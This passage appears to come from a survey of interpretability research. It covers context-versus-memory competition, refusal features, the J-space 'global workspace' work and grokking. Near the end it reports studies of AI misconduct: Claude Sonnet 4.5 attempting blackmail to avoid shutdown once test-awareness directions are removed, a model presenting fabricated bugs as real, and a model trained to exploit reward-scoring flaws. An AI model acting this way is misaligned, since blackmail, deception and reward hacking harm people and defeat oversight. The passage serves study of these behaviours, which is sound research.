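The last two heads worked against the context in the first case and supported it in the second. Campregher and colleagues found a similar head in Pythia-6.9B, which favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was almost zero, so a researcher looking only at averages would have dismissed it.

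Li and colleagues also found that combining successful interventions could make them less effective. They chose heads whose removal made the model more likely to answer from memory and tested them on prompts with a supporting paragraph. Removing the best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. They suggest that changing earlier heads alters the inputs to later ones, and therefore what the later ones do. Their own method avoids some of this by running the model twice, recording the outputs of the chosen heads in a normal run and adding scaled copies of them in the second.

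That method works by choosing heads with a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict, so not every head switches which source it favours. Still, the evidence suggests that heads serve both sources rather than dividing cleanly between them. GPT-2's two copy-suppressing heads have an unusually stable role, but they don't retrieve facts, so they aren't memory heads either.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, asked whether the context outweighs memory or suppresses it. They gave models that process both text and images a false statement about a building, celebrity or artwork, then asked a question that referred to the subject either by name or by a picture. When Gemma-3-12B was asked which country a building was in, it gave the remembered answer 2% of the time for named buildings and 83% of the time for pictured ones. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed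 little difference between the two.

The researchers studied three smaller models in more detail. When they prevented the words naming the subject from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When they repeated this but restored the MLP outputs at those words to their values in the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. The false statement therefore acts largely by changing the MLPs' outputs, which is the pattern for suppression in the fourth step of the test. If attention had simply added a stronger score for the false answer, restoring the MLP outputs would have made little difference.

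This result alone doesn't show whether the MLPs suppress the true answer or help produce the false one. But removing the early and middle MLPs changed the answers about named subjects relatively little, and suppression fits both results better. If those MLPs had been helping to produce the false answer, removing them should have weakened it.

For pictured subjects, blocking attention to the false statement had only a small effect, and removing the MLPs moved the models much further towards the context's answer. Paraselli and colleagues propose that the model takes more layers to identify a subject from a picture, and that by then the MLPs that recall facts have already run without being suppressed. How the two sources compete can therefore depend on how quickly the model identifies the subject.

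The winner also depends on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But changing only the wording of the question shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

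Filler text had large and inconsistent effects. Placing 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from the context from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. The same filler lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. A paragraph that supported the false statement raised the share in every model.

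Adding text to a prompt can change a model's answer even when the text contradicts nothing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which placing an irrelevant passage before a question changed the models' answers in over 60% of cases. A fair test of a false statement should therefore compare it with a neutral passage of the same length, because comparing it with no context mixes the effect of the conflict with that of the extra text.

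The context can also appear to win when the model has no remembered answer to compete with it. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without any false statement, the smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models could not name the author of a single book in the test. So when these models repeated a false author, the context was not overriding a remembered answer.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

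Competition can also determine whether a model answers at all. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it says it can't find a record of him.

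The researchers found that features promoting a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for known people and known answers inhibit them. Jordan's name activates these inhibiting features, so the model answers with the sport it recalls, while Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the model refuses.

To test this, they artificially activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The model stopped refusing and made up a sport for him. It had no fact to recall, so the change can't have come from a stronger memory, and turning off the refusal was enough to produce an answer.

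The known-entity features therefore outrank the refusal features in the same sense that component C outranked B in the invented verb-agreement example. They control whether the refusal features are active, even if they add little to any logit themselves. If the refusal features are fully off for Michael Jordan, the attribution graph for that question won't show them or their inhibition, but a comparison with an unfamiliar name reveals them.

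The arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. This explanation is plausible, but their graphs capture only part of the model's computation and cover only a few prompts.

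### Answers that lead in the middle layers

So far, the winner has been the answer that leads at the end, but the lead can also change during the forward pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for such reversals in questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far larger and better known. They tested 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion weights.

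They used the logit lens to compute, after each layer, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. From this they derived two measures. The first captures a change of mind:

change of mind = min(0, final difference) − lowest difference

It applies when the lowest difference is negative, and is otherwise zero. The second is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. If the right answer never takes the lead, they use the last layer. Here are three invented models with five layers each:

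| Springfield minus Chicago, by layer | Change of mind | Right answer stays ahead from |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −1.5, −0.8, 0.6, 2.0 | 1.5 | Layer 4 |
| −0.2, −0.9, −1.2, −1.4, −1.5 | 0 | Layer 5 (never ahead) |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 | 0 | Layer 1 |

On average over the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B resembled the first row, GPT-2 the second, and Llama-3.1 405B the third. Medium-sized models generally showed the largest shifts from the tempting answer to the correct one. This makes sense if small models can't shift away from the tempting answer and the largest ones hardly favor it to begin with.

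Hu and colleagues compared questions that had a tempting wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, with questions that didn't. When there was a tempting wrong answer, the right answer generally took longer to establish its lead. The shift in the models' preference between the two answers was also larger for questions about capitals and classifying animals, but not for judging logical arguments or for sentences that went against gender stereotypes. Adding these measures to the models' final probabilities improved predictions of how accurately and quickly people answered the same questions.

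A reversal of this kind is consistent with competition between a quick association and slower recall, but doesn't prove that it occurred. The logit lens shows which answer leads after each layer, but not why it leads. A single sequence of components that gradually refined one estimate could produce the same curve. The lens can also give misleading results in the early layers, because the model may not yet represent its answer in the form that the last layer uses. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a version of the lens trained for each layer, where one was available, and got similar results, which reduces this concern.

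The model may settle the conflict in an earlier layer than the one where a lead appears. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the remembered answer and the context's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, in every model family they tested. But in the models that Paraselli and colleagues studied, attention in the early layers already affected which answer would win. The outcome appears in the logits later, once other components have carried it to the last word.

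A reversal is therefore most useful for choosing where to intervene. In the Illinois example, a researcher could find the heads and MLPs that raise "Springfield" most around the layer where it overtakes "Chicago", and ablate them with later components frozen. If "Chicago" then keeps its lead, and weakening the earlier components that favoured it makes "Springfield" take the lead at an earlier layer, the two groups meet the test for competition.

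## Testing whether a few representations govern the rest

A component can outweigh every component it conflicts with and still affect only a small part of the network. In the verb-agreement example, component D added almost nothing to the logit difference but ranked first by breadth of access, which researchers can't measure by comparing logits. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations that rank high by breadth of access in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a small set of directions in the residual stream, each linked to a word, and argue that these directions play a role similar to that of conscious thoughts in the brain.

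### Global workspace theory

The comparison comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation, much like Fodor's modules. A shared workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it for all of them to use. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace, but can keep their balance or parse a sentence without using the workspace.

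Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs that information has entered the workspace in a human brain. The first is ignition, a jump in brain activity to a sustained and widespread state about a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness. A stimulus exactly at the threshold produces this state only some of the time. The second is limited capacity. For example, people who attend closely to one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

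Gurnee and colleagues use the theory to predict that a system should be able to report the contents of its workspace, use them in many different computations, and rely on them little for routine processing. They take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say particular words, immediately or later in the text. The logit lens is a similar method, but it leaves out the effect of the remaining layers, which the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates.

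Let h be the residual stream after some layer at position t. A small change in h alters the final residual stream at that position and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: it gives the rate at which each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of h. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and averaged the results:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts, all t, and all t′ ≥ t

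Multiplying an activation by J estimates what the later layers would, on average, turn it into. The model's output matrix W_U then converts the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is the *J-lens vector* for one token, and the token's score depends on the dot product of that vector with the activation.

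The averaging determines which directions the lens can find. In this invented example, the numbers are the effects of two directions on the logit of "spider":

| Direction | In one context | In another context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Second | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The first direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", so it appears in the lens. The second has a larger effect in both contexts, but its effects cancel. The lens therefore tends to show directions that make the same word more likely in most contexts, and can miss an influential direction whose effect depends on the context.

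Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens, especially in earlier layers. It also did better than the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction and tended to show the answer too early. On two-step questions, removing a direction identified by the J-lens changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction identified by either of the other lenses.

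### From words to a J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. The definition of the J-space therefore has to limit how many vectors a sum may use, or the space would include every activation. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the activations that are sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors with no negative strengths, where *k* is usually 25 or less.

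The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why the limit matters. If its three directions were J-lens vectors and *k* were 1, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. The activation (1, 1) is closest to the ray along (1, 0), so its J-space component would be (1, 0) and its remainder (0, 1). If *k* were 2, the J-space would fill the whole plane, so no activation would have a remainder.

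Researchers can remove a J-lens direction from an activation, or swap the strengths of two directions while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" lie along the first two axes and the activation is (4, 1, 2). The swap produces (1, 4, 2). Real J-lens vectors overlap, so the procedure first finds the pair of strengths that best fits the activation, then exchanges them.

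### Swaps inside and outside the J-space

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", that word ranked high in the lens output. After they swapped the model's representation of "soccer" for that of "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

In another test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

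A direction outside the J-space might work equally well in these swaps, so they don't show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two separately. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length) in the naming test, and 10–15% in the two-step test.

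| Part swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer first in two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The result in the last row explains most of the effect in the row above it. Changing the remainder can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. When the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the effect almost disappeared, so the remainder contributes to the J-space more than it competes with it.

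The two-step column is stronger evidence than the naming results. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to affect naming. The naming test also rescaled both parts to the same size, which enlarged the J-space component nearly four times relative to the remainder. The test therefore compares the two parts' influence at equal strength, not their contributions in a normal run.

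The "spider" vector might also contain a little of the answer, "8". In that case, swapping it could change the answer without changing any reasoning about animals. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different layers. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

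Arithmetic gives a more exact test. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. If later components calculate with these values, replacing them with the same number at different steps should give different answers.

| Swap | Answer that became most likely | Calculation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

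Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there.

### One representation with many readers

These swaps show that later components use a representation, but a single component using it would be enough to produce each result. To test whether many components use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent. The same swap produced the answer for China each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

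Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for numbers.

Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. So this test gives strong evidence of a widely shared representation for countries, but none for numbers.

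### Work that bypasses the J-space

Routine work should also not depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

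They made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the continuation could have drawn on the passage itself. A second experiment covered every position. A model that continues text with fixed line lengths has to keep track of how many characters it has used. When the task was simply to continue, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap of counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the question was how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases but put it in the J-space only when it had to report or reason about it. (The swap could hardly have affected the line breaks, since there were no numbers in the lens to exchange. The absence of the numbers is the real finding.)

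The two kinds of representation can also change independently. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's ranking, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Sentences actually in the past tense raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

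A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers. It spared the directions for tokens that the intact model was about to output, so as to disrupt the model's reasoning rather than its ability to produce words. Five of the fourteen tasks showed almost no loss even when the band was widest: multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging grammar. On seven others (two-step reasoning, analogies, a simple cipher, trivia, summaries, translation and sonnets), Sonnet 4.5 with these directions removed fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

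The last two tasks were versions of the same mathematics problems. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This makes sense if written steps replace intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the first group of tasks as shallow and the second as dependent on inferred content. But the model also mostly chooses or copies an answer in the first group, whereas it has to produce one in the second. Factual recall appears in both groups, as multiple-choice questions in the first and trivia in the second. The ablation may therefore harm free generation more than recognition, regardless of the reasoning a task requires.

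Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be circular. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Layers, capacity and wiring

The J-space has meaningful contents only from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale where Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In earlier layers, the lens mostly shows noise. Within this range, it often ranks the same word highest at neighbouring positions in the text, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. In the last few layers, the lens switches to the next word of the output.

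The researchers estimated capacity by adding J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The median within the band was about 25 vectors. After subtracting what the same number of random directions could explain, these vectors together accounted for at most 10% of the variance, so the J-space would rank low by total size.

Its rank by access depends on whether other components are built to use it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of the output:

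gain = size of the MLP's output for this direction / median size for random directions

The gain of J-lens vectors rose to about 10 in the middle of the network, while the gain of directions written by single neurons stayed near 1. However, a direction might behave differently when mixed with everything else in the residual stream.

A few very sensitive neurons could produce high gain, so they also counted how many neurons read from each kind of feature. They sorted sparse autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely each feature aligned with a few J-lens vectors, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. At the peak, the most aligned group contained the best match for 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%.

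Part of this advantage comes from the lens itself. A direction can have a large average effect on the final layer only if later layers pass it on, so the method tends to select directions that those layers amplify. The autoencoder found its features without the lens, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the lens still sorted the features into groups.

Information also has to move between positions in the text. Gurnee and colleagues examined weights to identify the 1% of attention heads in the band that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. They compared the effect of ablating these heads with that of ablating random heads in the same layers.

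| Measure | Relay heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remained, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

They also tested the heads by adding a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read that someone might have implanted a thought in it. The model later named the added concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they ablated the relay heads. Ablating random heads caused no drop. The relay heads matter far more for this kind of report than for ordinary prediction.

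### Competition for room

If the J-space has limited capacity, concepts should compete for places in it. Two concepts could then displace each other even if they don't favour opposite answers, so the logit difference wouldn't reveal this kind of competition.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which were among the top 25 lens words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared across the layers of the band combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, including words that came later in the list. The J-space seems to have represented the category rather than stored the list.

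When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals from the top 25. Within a category, words stayed there long after the model had read them, so they didn't just fade with time. But these are rankings, so a word can drop out because others rise above it, even if its own activation hasn't changed. Measuring the strength of each word's direction would show whether new words suppress the old ones.

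A second test gave the model two things to do while it copied an unrelated sentence. When it had to think about two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, tokens where one appeared in the lens also showed the other 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that paired separate prompts. When the second task was instead to work out 3² − 2, the concept and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer also reached the top five lens words in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model didn't also have to think about a concept. Competition therefore depended on the kind of task as well as the number of concepts.

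### Ambiguous inputs

Ignition predicts that the network should settle on one reading of an ambiguous input. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They then measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line between the activations for the two pure inputs:

share = (h_mixed − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

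A share of 0 means the activation has settled on country B, and a share of 1 means it has settled on country A. In the early layers, the share followed the mixture, so an input that was 60% A had a share of roughly 0.6. From about layer 38, the share was usually close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. With the most ambiguous mixtures, individual sentences settled on one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-space begins.

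The part of the activation outside the J-space also settled, only slightly later and less sharply, so the experiment doesn't show that the J-space determines the choice. Other components may determine the choice, which then becomes clear first in the J-space.

### Representations that restrain behaviour

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down that day was having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for those last two and similar words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", throughout the band. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

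| Result | Intact model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated half is about 1 in 10,000. So these directions seem to restrain blackmail. They aren't the only restraint, because the model declined in the other 167 runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

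It's less clear how the restraint works. The directions might suppress a plan for blackmail inside the network, or they might lead the model to write that it is being tested, and that statement might then steer it away from blackmail. The intact model didn't mention a test in about 52 runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. At the ablated model's rate, we would expect about four attempts. This hints that the directions can restrain the behaviour without a written statement, but the numbers are small and the versions of the scenario may differ. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the increase in blackmail comes from general disruption.

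Gurnee and colleagues included such a control in a simpler experiment. They gave the model 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one.

| Directions removed | Naming the implied concept | Avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied concept, early in the band | Almost unchanged | About five times as many failures |
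| Implied concept, late in the band | Worse | Fewer failures |

Early in the band, removing the direction for another concept of the same kind affected avoidance much less. The early direction for "France" therefore helps keep the word out of the answer, while the late one helps produce it. Removing the direction from the whole band at once could hide these opposing roles.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether removing certain directions would undo the effect of a training method. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on ethical principles, but never trained it on how to continue the tasks. They then tested how it reported software bugs that an agent had fabricated, scoring 0 for admitting the fabrication and 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions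 for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25, so these directions account for most of the improvement on this test. On a second test of deception, removing 63 such directions reversed only part of the gain and also made the untrained model worse.

Finding a word in the lens gives weaker evidence that it governs behaviour than an intervention does. For example, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training. The words may reveal a hidden objective, but only removing or changing their directions would show whether they drive the behaviour.

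### Objections and replies

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but point out several differences from the brain. In their first draft, they objected that there was no evidence of ignition and proposed tests with graded and threshold stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues then added the mixed-countries experiment. Dehaene and Naccache accept that it shows a rapid change to an all-or-none representation, but say it is still unclear whether the capacity limits resemble those in people.

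They also thought that 25 active concepts seemed too many, since human working memory holds about three or four items. In the word lists, many lens words can belong to a single idea, which largely answers this objection. The brain's workspace should have its own neurons with long-distance connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. This difference matters for neuroscience, but it doesn't affect whether the directions have broad access.

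A deeper difference is that brain activity can sustain itself by looping back, while information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a deep network can function like a loop for a limited number of steps, and that a model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back.

The researchers also do not claim to have found the isolated processors that a workspace is supposed to connect. This weakens the analogy, because broadcasting in workspace theory serves to overcome isolation, and a transformer's components already share the residual stream. The experiments measure which of the available directions components have learned to use.

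The J-lens has only one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as its first piece, "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each whole word from the average activations over passages leading up to that word. These vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as words got longer. But the new vectors sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Some J-lens readings also make no sense to the researchers, and a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related.

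Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers working on models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. They have released code, and a public demonstration applies the lens to open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. No one yet knows how small a model can be and still have a J-space.

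It is also unknown what puts a representation into the J-space. The line-length experiment shows that the question can determine whether a count enters, so some earlier components must respond to the question and control whether the count gets in. Like component C, which switched B on, they might contribute little to any logit. They would still rank above the J-space in power to switch, though below it in access.

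## Following competing circuits through training

A finished model shows only the circuit that prevailed, so researchers can look for the circuits it displaced in checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few developers publish many checkpoints, but *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that the Pythia models come with 154 for each model size, from random weights to 300 billion tokens of training.

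Checkpoints can also reveal that part of a finished model is left over from earlier in training. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI research must study training, gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class. A 2023 study found that these neurons, which once looked like a promising way to interpret networks, were a remnant of early training.

The procedure has three steps:

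1. Identify each circuit in a late checkpoint, using the interventions described earlier. If a circuit has faded by the end, use the last checkpoint where it is strong.
2. Measure each circuit's separate contribution at every checkpoint.
3. Repeat the training with different data or a different penalty on large weights, and see whether the winner changes.

The third step matters because one circuit can grow while another shrinks without either causing the other. In the second step, researchers should measure what the circuits do as well as which edges they contain. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) traced circuits for factual recall while a language model trained further on text similar to its original training data. New edges replaced many of the old ones within the first pass through the data. But different edges can carry out the same computation, as in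 the copying study, so this turnover doesn't show that the model began to recall facts differently.

### Late generalisation

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples but at first does badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new examples rises sharply long after its training accuracy has reached almost 100%. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by a number *p*. Adding hours on a clock works the same way with *p* = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

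Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which calculates them. Both favour the right answer on every training example, so they don't oppose each other in the way that two components of a trained model can. They compete because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is part of many training procedures:

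total loss = prediction loss + ½αP²

Here *P* is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits raise the probability the network assigns to the right answers, which lowers the prediction loss, but they usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small norm.

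Suppose either circuit can give the right answer a logit of 10 on every training example. The generalising circuit needs a norm of 30, however many examples there are. The memorising circuit has to store each example separately, so its squared norm increases by 1 per example. With α = 0.001, the penalties are:

| Training examples | Norm, memorising | Norm, generalising | Penalty, memorising | Penalty, generalising |
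|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The two circuits produce the same logits and therefore the same prediction loss, so they differ only in their penalties. The penalty is lower for memorising below 900 examples and for generalising above 900. Doubling α would double every penalty but leave the crossover at 900.

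With 1,600 examples, a network that has memorised them can still reduce its loss by shifting the work to the generalising circuit. Let *s* be the share of the logit that this circuit supplies. In a circuit with two layers of weights, doubling the squared norm doubles the output, so the total squared norm is

900s + 1,600(1 − s) = 1,600 − 700s

Every small increase in *s* therefore lowers the penalty. The logit on the training examples stays at 10. On a new example, the generalising circuit adds 10*s* to the right answer, while the memorising circuit might add 10(1 − *s*) to a wrong one. The network's answer changes from wrong to right when *s* passes one half, so accuracy can jump even though the circuits change gradually.

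The memorising circuit doesn't always disappear. With only one layer of weights, a circuit's squared norm grows with the square of its output. If the generalising circuit produces a share *s* of the output, the total squared norm is 900*s*² + 1,600(1 − *s*)². This is lowest at *s* = 0.64, so the memorising circuit would still produce 36% of the output. Varma and colleagues show that either outcome is possible, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its norm.

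Efficiency explains which circuit eventually dominates, but not why generalisation comes late. Late generalisation also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables whose strengths were set by gradient descent. Performance on new examples improved late only when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. It never improved when that table was less efficient, and it improved from the start when both tables were learned equally fast.

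### Tests of circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested their account on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible problems. They trained some networks on random labels so that these could only memorise. For the generalising circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the algorithm known to solve this task. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but generalising networks did not. Both kinds of network varied considerably between random seeds.

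The account also predicts that grokking can be reversed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to generalise perfectly and trained them further on only a subset of their training problems. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other problems fell almost to zero. This happened at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as in the invented example. The generalising circuit still fit the smaller dataset, so its decline is good evidence that the amount of data affects which circuit wins.

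Near the crossover, the two circuits might also jointly determine a network's output. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training problems, at least six networks ended with intermediate accuracy on new problems, including one at 83%.

The explanation's main weakness is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised without it and ended with a higher norm, and concludes that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their account was incomplete, and suggested that gradient descent itself may favour the generalising circuit much as weight decay does. The higher norm doesn't refute the efficiency claim, because that claim compares norms at equal logits, and without weight decay the logits can keep growing.

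*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised, with a median ratio of 0.42. Networks whose norm fell faster also generalised sooner. This fits the efficiency account but is only a correlation. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) offers another explanation. It argues that far more weight settings generalise than only memorise, so a network could reach a generalising solution even if that solution were no more efficient. The efficiency account is therefore best supported in networks trained with weight decay.

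### Circles in modular addition

The generalising circuit can itself result from a competition. Networks that learn addition modulo *p* often place the numbers on circles, with the number *t* at an angle of 360° × *kt*/*p*. Each frequency *k* puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, which gives 29 distinct circles for *p* = 59.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn a vector for each number and pass two of these vectors to an MLP. The random starting vectors contain every circle weakly, but usually only three to five remain after training. Ding and colleagues measured each circle's strength with a Fourier transform, which separates the vectors into their frequencies.

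Circles that started out stronger survived more often (a correlation of 0.85). To test whether starting strength caused survival, the researchers changed it for only one circle. That circle almost always survived when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker. Circles that shrank more slowly in the first few steps also tended to survive. A simple classifier using both starting strength and early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

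Without weight decay, every circle survived and the network didn't generalise. Fewer circles survived as weight decay increased from zero, and more could survive when the vectors were longer.

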